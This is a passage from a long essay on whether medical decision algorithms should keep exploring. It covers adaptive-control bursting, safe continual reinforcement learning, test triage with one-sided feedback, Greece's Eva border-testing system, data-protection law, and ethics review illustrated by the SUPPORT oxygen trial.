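This is the same λ_min that measured the variety of patients in the previous section. For the stable patient, every φ is (1, 1), so λ_min is zero no matter how many readings the pump takes.

*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed such bursts in several widely used estimation algorithms and suggested adding input signals that vary at many frequencies, which amounts to deliberate exploration. A reviewer objected that algorithms in a 1981 textbook don't burst, so the failure is not inevitable. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) also includes bursting among the failures that engineers can explain and prevent.

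Freezing the estimates also works. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe a related slow instability that also appears as a drift, and they say it is not seen in feedback systems with fixed parameters. A pump that keeps updating its estimates but never explores can therefore be more dangerous than one whose estimates are frozen or one that varies its rate a little. The updating pump loses what it learned because it discounts old data, which the clinic had to do to catch the faulty tablets.

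### Robots that keep learning through a change

A system that keeps exploring and updating can still break its safety limits just after conditions change. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested eight learning methods on three simulated robots in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. A running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to move as fast as possible under a speed limit while losing and regaining legs every million steps. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping over a coffee mug.

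The methods differed in whether they included a safety rule and whether they had protection against forgetting. That protection was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parts of a neural network that mattered for earlier tasks. The table shows five of the eight methods. The safety cost measures speeding for the cheetah and the mug's tilt for the arm. Forgetting is the share of a method's earlier improvement on a task that had been lost when the task returned.

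| Method | Safety rule | Protection against forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Cheetah: forgetting | Arm: safety cost | Arm: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | 7,368 | 0.24 | 112,210 | 89% |
| PPO+EWC | No | Yes | 6,423 | 0.24 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | Yes | No | 496 | 0.59 | 68,818 | 85% |
| CPPO-PID | Yes | No | 577 | 0.24 | 18,057 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | Yes | Yes | 393 | 0.18 | 25,014 | 14% |

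Safe EWC, one of two methods that Coursey and colleagues designed, did well on the cheetah. On the arm, Safe EWC and CPPO-PID had low safety costs but almost never completed the task. Their low costs may reflect inactivity, since an arm that does little is unlikely to knock over a mug. The arm's safety costs also varied so much across each method's five runs that small differences between methods are not meaningful.

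CPO's violations jumped when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, a task it had already learned. A clinic should therefore expect the most risk just after a change, even if its safety limit stays the same.

The experiments rested on two assumptions that a hospital can't make. The changes were sudden and the methods were told when each one happened, whereas a hospital may not notice for months that its patients have changed. Safety was also a soft constraint on average cost, so a single bad violation was acceptable. Coursey and colleagues leave imperfect detection and hard limits as open problems. They also didn't test a frozen controller, so the study can't show whether it would have been safer to stop learning. Stopping might have been safer for the cheetah and the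 ant, since a robot that runs badly rarely breaks a speed limit, but poor performance doesn't protect patients in a clinic that keeps giving the faulty tablets.

LILAC+, a safety layer for learning systems, changes the limits themselves when conditions change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tested it on a simulated car merging onto a motorway while the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise varied. The layer forecasts these conditions and requires larger gaps when it expects denser traffic. It also computes

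ρ = speed of adaptation the forecast change requires / speed of adaptation the system can manage

and tightens the limits in advance when ρ is above 1. A third mechanism spreads the remaining allowance for safety costs over the steps still to come.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97 per cent of the violations. Adapting them removed two-thirds of the rest but reduced reward by about 8 per cent. The adaptive car also kept less clearance than the one with fixed limits, so it wasn't simply more cautious all the time. But the layer read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so it didn't have to infer them, which is the hardest part of the problem. Tomashevskiy says the layer's safety properties depend on accurate detection and forecasting, and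 on a safe action being available.

### Finding out in time

A hospital that has stopped exploring can try to catch up with change in four ways, the simplest of which is a scheduled review. An annual review is too slow for the faulty tablets, because if their toxicity rises just after one review, about 100 more reactions than the limit allows will occur before the next. The five-weekly batches are much better. But neither would reveal the antidote's effect if the reviewers looked only at the clinic's own results, so they should also check what has changed about the treatments that nobody receives.

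Approval tests check each proposed update before it reaches patients, usually with a hypothesis test of whether the new version beats the old one. Feng points out in *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms* that such tests control the rate of mistaken approvals only if the data stay stable over time. If they don't, a version that passed on last spring's patients can fail on this autumn's.

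Feng's alternative runs a family of approval strategies, from optimistic ones that approve quickly to a pessimistic one that withdraws approval altogether. It weights each strategy by its past performance:

weight of strategy i ∝ exp(−η · Lᵢ)

Lᵢ is the strategy's total loss so far, and η sets how fast the weights change. With η at 0.1, a strategy whose total loss is 20 points higher than another's gets about an eighth of the other's weight. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) reports that in simulations and data analyses the method learned to abstain when drops in performance were common, and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

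The method can only evaluate an update using the outcomes that the hospital observes. If alerts have prevented deaths, the monitoring data contain the same inverted labels as the training data, and a model that has stopped recognizing a real risk may look accurate. An update trained on the clinic's own records will also never recommend the high dose, so the method would have no such change to approve.

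A third remedy is to resume exploration for a limited time when a change is detected. CURATE.AI did something similar when it recalibrated after its patient's COVID-19 infection. If toxic reactions are treatable, the clinic could test the antidote by giving the high dose to at most 25 patients and stopping at the sixth reaction. The trial has a 97 per cent chance of running to the end if the antidote works, and a 92 per cent chance of stopping early, typically after about 17 patients, if it doesn't. Either way, no more than six patients have a reaction, compared with about four if all 25 had taken the medium dose.

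Twenty-five patients are enough to show that the high dose is probably no longer far over the limit, but not that it helps more people than the medium dose. The clinic would need about 1,400 patients on each dose to detect a difference between 0.65 and 0.70 with the usual statistical standards.

A statistical alarm on the medium dose would never trigger the trial, because the antidote doesn't change that dose's results. The clinic would have to explore periodically without an alarm, or wait until a pharmacist reads about the antidote.

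The remaining option is to use evidence from outside the clinic. A published trial of the high dose with the antidote could give good estimates of both benefit and toxicity before any of the clinic's patients took the combination. It would miss changes specific to the clinic, such as the faulty tablets, and its participants may have been younger or healthier than the clinic's patients. The clinic could use the trial to justify giving the high dose, then use its own 25 patients to check whether the result holds locally.

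Imported evidence also depends on exploration somewhere else. To learn whether a dose is still too toxic, as it was in the old data, the trial's organisers have to give it to people. If every hospital waited for another to do this, the high dose would stay on record at 0.35 in all of them.

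## Limits on data: what a triage system cannot see or may not collect

The fifth premise of the case for stopping, that nobody would permit a system to explore in routine care anyway, is partly about data. Privacy law restricts what a hospital may record and reuse, but the more basic problem is that a triage system learns nothing about the people it passes over.

### The group that never gets a test

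Every patient in the three-dose clinic produces an outcome, but a triage system that decides who gets a test sees results only for the people it tests. Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or "apple tasting", because a taster learns whether an apple is good only by biting it. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) explains that this differs from a bandit problem because testing a person reveals what both choices would have meant. A positive test, for example, also shows that sending the person home would have been a mistake. The system learns nothing about the people it doesn't test, so it can't check its decisions not to test them.

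Suppose 1,000 people a day arrive at a region's hospitals, and the laboratories can process 100 tests for an infection that often causes no symptoms. The figure for group C dates from before an outbreak.

| Group | Arrivals a day | Estimated share infected | True share infected | Infected arrivals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 10% | 10% | 15 |
| B | 650 | 2% | 2% | 13 |
| C | 200 | 1% | 15% | 30 |

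A greedy system gives all 100 tests to group A and finds about ten infections a day, as it predicted. Thirty infected people from group C go home untested every day. The estimate for group C stays at 1 per cent no matter how often the system updates.

Suppose the hospitals reserve five of the 100 tests for group C. Over a 30-day month, those 150 tests should find one or two infections if the estimate is right, and 22 or 23 at the true rate. The hospitals would probably notice the error much sooner, because the first week's 35 tests have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least three infections, compared with half a per cent if the estimate were right. Moving the regular tests to group C would then raise the number of infections found from ten a day to 15. Group A would then lack fresh data, so the reserved tests would have to move there.

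The reserve takes tests from group A, raising the number of people there who go untested each day from 50 to 55. Over the month, 150 more people miss a test, about 15 of whom are infected. The extra infections found in group C more than make up for this, but only because the old estimate was wrong. If it had been right, a system with the reserve would have found 13 or 14 fewer infections than the 300 that a greedy system finds in a month. If the true figure were 5 per cent, the reserve would reveal the error, but most of the tests should still go to the same places.

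*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a greedy system can get stuck in this way even when nothing changes. In the paper's example, a tenth of arrivals belong to a group that shares no features with anyone else. The group's true value exceeds the cutoff for selection by no more than the standard error of the estimate from the initial sample. The estimate then has at least a 16 per cent chance of falling below the cutoff, and if it does, the system may never select anyone from that group again. The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to time.

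The theorem covers groups that are only just worth selecting, so each missed person is a small loss. Bad luck is less likely to hide a group like C. If the group's true rate is 15 per cent, the chance that its first 20 tests are all negative is about 4 per cent, so an outdated estimate is the more likely cause of such a large error.

To avoid the trap, Jiang and colleagues select a person x whenever

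estimate(x) + ρ√(xᵀA⁻¹x) > c

where c is the cutoff and A summarises the features of everyone selected so far. The square root is large for people unlike those already tested, and ρ sets how much weight that uncertainty gets. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, and it stops selecting a group once there is enough evidence that the group is below the cutoff.

They also analysed a system that tests everyone at first and then freezes. To guarantee an average loss of at most ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε³ people, compared with 1/ε² for their rule. With ε at 0.01 and constants ignored, that is a million people instead of 10,000. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the frozen system does worse. Exploration also doesn't always perform better in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study of spam filtering in which a greedy strategy outperformed one that explored by randomly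 letting some suspected spam through.

Testing everyone at first is also impossible with only 100 tests a day. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) instead explores a little in every round, because accepting everyone at the start produces many false positives. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that a system can learn the best policy from the data its own decisions produce if it explores, but may fail to if it uses a fixed threshold.

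If a hospital can vary the number of tests, it could set a limit on errors. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) describes a hospital that tests as few patients as it can while keeping the share it misclassifies below a threshold α. But a system can meet an overall threshold while neglecting one group. The greedy system above misses 48 infected people per 1,000 arrivals, so it would satisfy an α of 5 per cent without ever testing group C.

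### When tested patients give the wrong lesson

Doctors also choose whom to test, and a model trained on the results can be worse than no model for the patients they did not test. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) have a heart condition that the ECG cannot show. Doctors test 90 per cent of them because of chest pain or blood results, but only 10 per cent of the patients without the condition. The condition is then present in 32 per cent of the tested patients with normal ECGs and 0.6 per cent of the untested ones. A model that uses only ECGs and is trained only on tested patients will therefore treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger.

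Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in emergency patients. They trained three models to predict from an ECG who would need a stent or bypass operation, using patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. They then measured how often each model ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, which would happen half the time by chance. The models ranked 74 to 77 per cent of these pairs correctly among catheterised patients, but only 38 to 48 per cent among untested patients.

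The two results use different outcomes. Nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries, so Schubert and colleagues looked at who died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. That difference may explain some of the drop, but comparing models trained on different conditions suggests that the proposed mechanism matters too. On the same 30-day outcome, models trained on heart conditions that usually show on an ECG got 68 to 71 per cent of pairs right, while a model trained on unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, got 31 per cent.

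More data from patients whom doctors select in the same way will not solve this problem. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, the problem appeared even when the model knew every tested patient's risk perfectly. Randomly testing some of the patients doctors would not select would help, but catheterisation is too invasive for people who seem healthy. Following up untested patients, as Schubert and colleagues did, is safer but slower.

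### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece used Eva, a triage system with reserved tests, to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 of its ports of entry. Hamsa Bastani, who had also co-written the proof that varied patients can replace exploration, helped design it. The main study, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in Nature in 2021. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, explains how the system worked.

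In August and September, about 42,000 households a day filled in the travel form, and Greece could test about 17 per cent of arrivals. Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country, and estimated each type's infection rate from the previous two weeks of tests. Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw rates for small countries were almost all noise. Their typical error was about nine times the typical infection rate, and forecasting zero for everyone would have been more accurate.

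Eva therefore combined each type's own results with the average across types:

estimate = S/(S + n) × average rate + n/(S + n) × observed rate

Here n is the number of travellers of that type tested in the past two weeks, and S sets how much weight the average gets. Suppose S is 300 and the average is 0.2 per cent. If one of 100 travellers from a small country tests positive, the observed rate is 1 per cent but the estimate is 0.4 per cent. If 30 of 3,000 from a large country test positive, the observed rate is also 1 per cent but the estimate is 0.93 per cent.

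Eva allocated tests by giving each type a score that combined its estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about it. It went down the ranking until the tests ran out, so most went to high-risk types and a few to types with uncertain rates. It counted the value of learning only for the next day, because infection rates changed so quickly that results were soon out of date. The team argued that a purely greedy system would have had no recent data on moderate-risk types after a few days and would have missed a sudden outbreak among them.

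Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results. A system that ignored pending tests would keep testing the same uncertain type of traveller until the first results came back. Eva updated its uncertainty as if each pending test would return the expected result. In a calculation for 1 September, the version without this correction tested over half of the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 per cent of those from a country with 2.89. With the correction, Eva tested nearly everyone from the country with the higher rate and very few from the other.

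The team estimates that in the peak season Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.36 times as many after the peak. Greece had originally planned to test at random. Compared with policies based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive tests, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many in the peak season. The team calculated what the other policies would have found rather than running them alongside Eva. None of the comparisons was with a greedy version of Eva, so they show the value of learning from test results but not how much the exploratory tests contributed.

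Some of the team's collaborators at first thought the exploratory tests were wasteful. Bastani and colleagues answered with charts showing that an uncertain estimate could hide a high-risk group. The *Nature* editorial *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021) raised the broader concern that governments were eager to use big data in emergencies and needed scientists' help with the legal, ethical and practical groundwork. Eva is also unusual, since the review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found that few of the systems it covered had solved large-scale problems in practice.

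### Testing someone and withholding care

The usual moral objection to exploration is that it makes one person worse off for the sake of others. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) says it can be "repugnant to harm an individual today" for a possible benefit to hypothetical future people. Exploring by withholding care harms the patient directly. In the earlier example of hospital alerts, withholding an alert from doctors raised a patient's chance of dying from 20 to 40 per cent.

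An exploratory test gives its recipient more attention than the current estimates justify. A traveller loses some time to a swab and goes into quarantine only if the test is positive. But when tests are scarce, somebody else goes without one. In the triage example, the reserve lowers each group A member's chance of a test from 67 to 63 per cent. A tenth of the group are infected, so each member has about a one in 300 chance of carrying an infection that the hospitals miss because of the reserve.

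The burden is therefore small and spread over many people, and the hospitals can assign it by lottery so that no one is singled out. The greedy system isn't neutral either, because it gives group C no chance of a test. Jiang and colleagues warn that this kind of neglect can systematically disadvantage minority groups. The case for exploratory testing is much weaker when the test is dangerous, as with catheterisation, or when a missed case is likely to be fatal.

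### Few patients, late outcomes and infrequent changes

Exploration may also yield too little information to be worth doing. Suppose two travellers a day arrive in Greece from a small country for two weeks, and Greece tests all 28. Even if the infection rate among travellers from that country is 2 per cent, ten times the typical rate, there is a 57 per cent chance that every test is negative. Combining the country's data with data from other countries helps, as long as the countries really are similar.

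Late outcomes are more dangerous in dosing than at a border. If toxic reactions took 12 weeks to appear, the three-dose clinic would treat about 230 patients before it saw the first one. The trial described earlier, of the high dose with an antidote, would stop at the sixth reaction. If all 25 patients took the dose before any reactions appeared, that rule would not protect any of them, and about nine would have a reaction if the antidote didn't work. Treating five patients at a time and waiting 12 weeks after each group would restore most of the protection, but the trial would take more than a year.

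Eva's correction for pending results could help the clinic avoid giving an uncertain dose to too many people. If the clinic had 25 outcomes for a dose and 75 more pending, it could count all 100 patients when deciding whether to keep exploring that dose. But it should not count the pending patients as evidence that the dose is safe.

Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *Online learning for healthcare treatment recommendation* (2023), a recorded talk, says that doctors cannot explore at random or change prescriptions often because this may make patients anxious. The objection to frequent changes is strongest for systems like CURATE.AI, which learn by varying one patient's dose. A clinic can instead try different doses on different patients and keep each patient's dose constant.

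Changes to the treatment rule can also be rare. *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (Lansdell, Triantafillou and Kording, 2019) considers rules that treat everyone whose measurement, such as blood pressure, is above a threshold. The system estimates the effect of treatment as data come in but does not change the threshold until it falls outside the plausible range. One version then moves the threshold as little as possible, which makes the change more likely to be an improvement. Another moves it to the current best estimate, which leads to fewer changes. In simulations and an analysis of infant health data, the method learned a good policy with few changes.

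Lansdell and colleagues' bound on regret is too general as stated. They claim to prove that regret grows no faster than roughly √T for any system that avoids treatments the data have ruled out, including greedy ones. But a greedy clinic stuck on the low dose never uses a dose the data have ruled out, and its regret still grows in proportion to T.

### What data law restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, limits what an organisation may collect and how it may reuse it. Under the purpose limitation rule, an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR treats scientific research as a compatible use if there are suitable safeguards. The data minimisation rule requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

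The GDPR bans the use of health data by default, with exceptions that include medical care, health service management, public health and research. A hospital that wants its triage system to learn from this data should therefore name learning as a purpose from the start and identify the exception it relies on. A software company that wants to use the same data to improve a product it sells elsewhere needs its own justification.

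These rules apply when a hospital records a result and reuses it, not when it chooses which patient to test or which dose to give. They therefore restrict a greedy system that updates as much as one that explores. The GDPR does limit fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, whether or not the software is exploring.

Eva shows that a system can explore under the GDPR, at least in a public health emergency. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the designers worked with lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers to decide how detailed the data could be. Travellers gave their age group, gender, country and region of origin, date and place of entry, and destination in Greece. Eva used the data in aggregated form. In Exemplars in Global Health's *machine learning tool slowed the spread of covid in greece*, Bastani says the team was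 surprised by how little information Eva needed and did not have to ask travellers about their occupation or itinerary.

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in 2025, will make it easier to reuse health records from many hospitals. Most of its rules on reuse apply from 2029. Applicants will need a permit from a public body and will normally have to analyse the records inside a secure computing environment. They may use the records for purposes such as training and testing algorithms, but not to make decisions that harm the people the records describe. Patients can opt out of having their records reused.

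The permit process suits a system revised yearly much better than one that updates overnight. The pooled records will also contain only the choices that hospitals made, so they can help reveal infections among people like those in group C only if at least one hospital tests such people.

In the United States, privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) distinguish health care operations from research. Operations include quality improvement, as long as generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose of any resulting study. A hospital can use patient records for operations without each patient's authorisation, but it must use only the minimum information necessary. For research, it generally needs authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or data stripped of most identifying details.

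The same five reserved tests could count as either operations or research. They are more likely to count as operations if the hospital wants only to improve its own triage, and as research if it designs them to answer a question for medicine in general. HIPAA controls how the hospital uses the records in both cases. Ethics review separately addresses whether the hospital may run the tests without the patients' consent.

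### When less data makes a learner less safe

Suppose a privacy office decides that the triage system does not need the detail that separates group B from group C. The two become one group of 850 people, of whom 43, or about 5 per cent, are infected. The regular tests stay with group A because its rate is higher, at 10 per cent. The five reserved tests now go to the combined group at random, and only about 35 of the month's 150 reach people in group C. The 150 tests find seven or eight infections, which confirms the 5 per cent average but hides group C's rate of 15 per cent. More exploration would make the average more precise without revealing that difference.

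Extra detail can also do harm, because it divides the same number of tests among more groups. Using every combination of age group, gender and region would have given Eva more than 500,000 types of traveller. The team checked which details improved the predictions and used only those. Over the summer, the team never needed to separate travellers by age or gender, and it created only a few types based on region. A hospital could do the same by running a short pilot that collects the facts doctors consider important, then dropping those that don't affect decisions or safety.

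Data minimisation is riskiest when it removes records of people whom the system did not select. Schubert and colleagues could not have discovered that the ECG models failed outside the tested group without records of untested patients, yet a hospital may see these as the easiest to delete because they contain no test result. The hospital also needs to record whether it tested each person because of a high estimated risk or to explore. If it mixes the two, exploratory results from group C, where 15 per cent are infected, will make the people the system normally selects look slightly sicker than they are. The GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, which gives the hospital an argument for keeping both kinds of record, provided it can show that the system needs them.

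## Ethics review: when exploring counts as research on patients

Ethics review, unlike data law, controls whether a hospital may choose a patient's treatment partly to learn from it. The claim that nobody would permit exploration in routine care has its most serious argument here:

1. A system that explores gives some patients a treatment for what it will teach.
2. Giving patients a treatment for what it will teach is research.
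3. Research on patients needs an ethics board's approval and the patients' consent.
4. A hospital therefore needs both for as long as its system explores.

This conclusion is weaker than a ban but still a heavy demand on a hospital that thinks of the software as equipment rather than a study. The first premise follows from the definition of exploration, and the other two depend on the rules.

### What the Common Rule counts as research

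The main US regulations are the Common Rule, which federal agencies share. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

An exploring algorithm easily meets the first half of the definition, because it records every choice, the probability of making that choice and the outcome. The second half is harder to apply because the rule doesn't define "generalizable". The three-dose clinic can say that it is only improving its own care if it never shares its estimates. But that claim is hard to defend for a manufacturer that pools results from 40 hospitals and sends the revised estimates to another hospital, even if the software is identical.

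Hospitals often describe projects like this as quality improvement. The Common Rule has no exemption by that name, but HHS says in its guidance that most quality improvement falls outside the definition of research. One of its examples is a group of hospitals that adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors fall. HHS also says that a project may count as research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention and collects outcomes as scientific evidence of how well the intervention works. An intention to publish doesn't settle whether a project is research. The guidance is non-binding and predates the 2018 rule, but HHS says it still reflects the department's general thinking.

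Exploration is closer to the untested intervention. The clinic gives a dose because it doesn't know how well that dose works. *How to Determine if a Project Is Human Subjects Research* also notes that a quality improvement project sometimes develops into research. If a clinic began by tuning its own doses, its project could become research when it agreed to share the results with the manufacturer.

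A greedy system can also be part of a research project if someone studies its records to produce generalizable knowledge. But exploration changes the treatment itself for the sake of the study. If the project is research, assigning patients to doses to evaluate the effects of those doses also makes it a clinical trial under the Common Rule.

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a privately funded project may fall outside it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate definition of research, which, according to Marshall University, covers experiments that involve a "test article", such as an experimental drug or device, and at least one human subject. That wording doesn't mention generalisable knowledge, so keeping the results in-house may not be enough to avoid review.

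The third premise is too strong, because a board can waive consent. It may do so only if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm the patients' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must inform patients afterwards. Minimal risk means that any harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. A brushing reminder plausibly meets this standard, but a dose with a 35 per cent chance of toxicity does not.

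The average added risk can hide a much larger risk to some patients. If the clinic gives a random dose to 5 per cent of patients and the medium dose to everyone else, exploration adds about a one in 600 chance of a toxic reaction for the average patient. For the one patient in 60 who is randomly given the high dose, it adds a one in five chance. The clinic would also need consent from all 1,000 patients a year, because any of them could be given a random dose.

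### Should research and care be separate?

The *Belmont Report* (1979), which the Common Rule cites for its ethical principles, sets out the traditional view. It defines medical practice as treatment designed solely to benefit the individual patient, and research as activity designed to produce generalisable knowledge. Any activity with an element of research should undergo review because research can create a conflict of interest. A doctor who is also running a study has a reason unrelated to the patient's health to choose a particular treatment, and a sick person who trusts the doctor may not notice. Exploration is a clear case of this conflict.

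In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass, Tom Beauchamp and colleagues (2013) reject the separation between research and care. They argue that ordinary care can expose patients to poorly tested treatments with no ethics review, while a low-risk comparison of two common drugs may need a full protocol. They would hold all of a health system's activities to the same obligations, which include respecting patients' rights, giving each patient the best clinical care and learning from that care. Patients would also be obliged to contribute to that learning.

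Peter Pronovost, one of the co-authors, had seen the traditional approach go wrong. He led a project in which intensive care units in Michigan used a checklist to prevent catheter infections and tracked the results. Infections fell sharply. In 2007, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for the health department, faulted the project for lacking proper review and consent. Early the next year, it accepted that hospitals could go on using the checklist as part of ordinary care.

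The learning health care view would make it easier for an exploring system to randomise between two doses that doctors already use interchangeably, but it keeps the duty to give each patient the best care. In a 2014 article on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and Kass also accepted lighter consent only in a health system that is open with patients about its studies and involves them in oversight. A hospital whose software randomises doses without telling patients would meet neither condition.

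Both views assume that people design the study. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) warns that "autonomous experimentation", in which AI systems run the experiments themselves, raises urgent questions in areas like healthcare, and that some common safeguards may be hard to apply to it. The page for the Microsoft project behind the paper, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, says there has been very little debate about how these experiments affect people.

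The three-dose clinic shows why ordinary review might not suit an adaptive algorithm. A board normally approves a protocol that states each participant's chance of getting each treatment, but under the algorithm the odds for next year's patients depend on outcomes that haven't happened yet. The first patient might have an even chance of getting the low dose and the thousandth a 2 per cent chance. The board can still approve the rule that sets the odds and limit how far they may move.

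### Equipoise when the estimates favour one dose

Researchers usually justify randomising patients by equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. On the strictest reading, the evidence must be exactly balanced, and a learning system could lose equipoise after its first patient. Benjamin Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, considered that standard too fragile. He proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment. Under this standard, a doctor can lean towards one treatment and still offer patients the trial.

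By Freedman's standard, a learner's estimates can favour one action while equipoise still holds. In the earlier example, the low dose had helped five of ten patients and the medium dose four of ten. No panel of pharmacologists would change its practice over a difference of one patient. If all benefit rates were equally plausible at the start, there is still about a one in three chance that the medium dose is better.

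Suppose each dose has now had 100 patients, and the low dose has helped 50 and the medium dose 65. The chance that the medium dose is better is about 98 per cent. If its toxicity is acceptable, most doctors would want it for their patients. Equipoise then no longer justifies giving patients the low dose just to have fresh data, which is a problem for the permanent exploration that would detect drift. But new evidence can restore equipoise. News of the antidote, for example, could make experts disagree about the high dose before anyone at the clinic has taken it.

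Equipoise also depends on everything clinicians know, whereas the software may have only its own data. The software's estimate for the high dose may be very uncertain, but that doesn't justify trying the dose if every specialist already knows it is too toxic. Even when experts disagree, patients may have their own reasons to prefer one dose. Someone who is very afraid of side effects might choose the low dose although it is less likely to work, so equipoise doesn't replace consent.

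### SUPPORT and the risks of usual care

The Surfactant, Positive Pressure, and Oxygenation Randomized Trial (SUPPORT) challenges the idea that a system can avoid these problems by choosing only among treatments that doctors already use. Between 2005 and 2009, it enrolled 1,316 infants born at 24 to 27 weeks of pregnancy. Too much oxygen can damage a premature infant's eyes (retinopathy), and too little can injure the brain or kill. Hospitals commonly kept blood oxygen saturation between 85 and 95 per cent. The trial randomly assigned infants to the lower or upper part of that range, and used monitors with altered readings so that staff wouldn't know which group an infant was in.

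The SUPPORT Study Group (2010) reported the results in *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants*.

| Outcome | Target of 85–89% | Target of 91–95% |
|---|---|---|
| Died before discharge | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe retinopathy, among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |
| Death or severe retinopathy | 28.3% | 32.1% |

The lower target led to about one more death for every 27 infants and one fewer case of severe retinopathy for every 11 survivors. The difference in the combined outcome, the trial's main measure, could easily have been due to chance.

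In March 2013, OHRP told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, that the consent forms had not adequately described the foreseeable risks, including blindness, neurological damage and death. The university had told parents in its form that it foresaw no increase in risk because all the treatments were standard care.

Leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the trial, defended it, as did a large group of ethicists and doctors. They argued that both targets lay within usual care and that nobody had known the lower one would lead to more deaths. Infants in both arms had also died less often than eligible infants outside the trial, although healthier infants may have been more likely to enrol. Ruth Macklin and colleagues sided with the regulator in *The OHRP and SUPPORT — Another View* (2013). They argued that the trial had changed how doctors treated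 individual infants, and that its purpose was to compare outcomes that parents would obviously care about.

In June 2013, OHRP stood by its criticism but suspended enforcement, conceding that the rules needed to be clearer. In its 2014 draft guidance, it counted the risks of standard treatments as research risks if a trial changed which of those risks some participants faced. Parents sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because they had not shown that the trial injured their children.

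The critics were right about consent, which concerns what may happen to a particular infant, although the defenders had a good case that enrolment did not make infants worse off on average. The same applies to a dosing system that randomises patients between the low and medium doses. Both doses are permitted, but a patient who gets the low dose has a 15-point lower chance of benefit and a 10-point lower chance of toxicity. A consent form that described both doses only as standard would omit this difference, which is what the patient most needs to know.

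### Stopping rules and monitoring committees

Trials limit exploration with stopping rules, which specify in advance what results should end or change the study. A data monitoring committee of clinicians and statisticians independent of the trial team reviews the results while patients are still enrolling and recommends whether to continue. The treating doctors usually don't see these early results, so they can't be influenced by them.

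Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a committee runs a standard test at the 5 per cent level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. Committees therefore usually require stronger evidence to stop a trial early.

Three sister trials to SUPPORT, together called BOOST II, compared the same oxygen targets in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The British and Australian trials stopped recruiting early after an interim analysis found more deaths at the lower target. *Oxygen Saturation and Outcomes in Preterm Infants* (BOOST II groups, 2013) reported death rates of 23.1 per cent at the lower target and 15.9 per cent at the higher one among the 1,187 infants whose monitors had updated software.

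A separate committee is not redundant even though an exploring algorithm already shifts patients towards whatever seems to work, as the SUPPORT figures show. Suppose a Thompson sampling system had tried to minimise the combined outcome, death or severe retinopathy. Given the final results, it would have sent roughly nine in ten new infants to the lower oxygen target, where more infants died. A committee can look at deaths separately, even if the designers gave the algorithm the wrong score.

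For the three-dose clinic, a simple stopping rule would be to pause the trial if at least 14 of the first 50 patients on the medium dose have a toxic reaction. At the dose's true toxicity of 0.15, the rule would pause the trial unnecessarily about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent of the time if the toxicity were 0.35, when a pause would be warranted.

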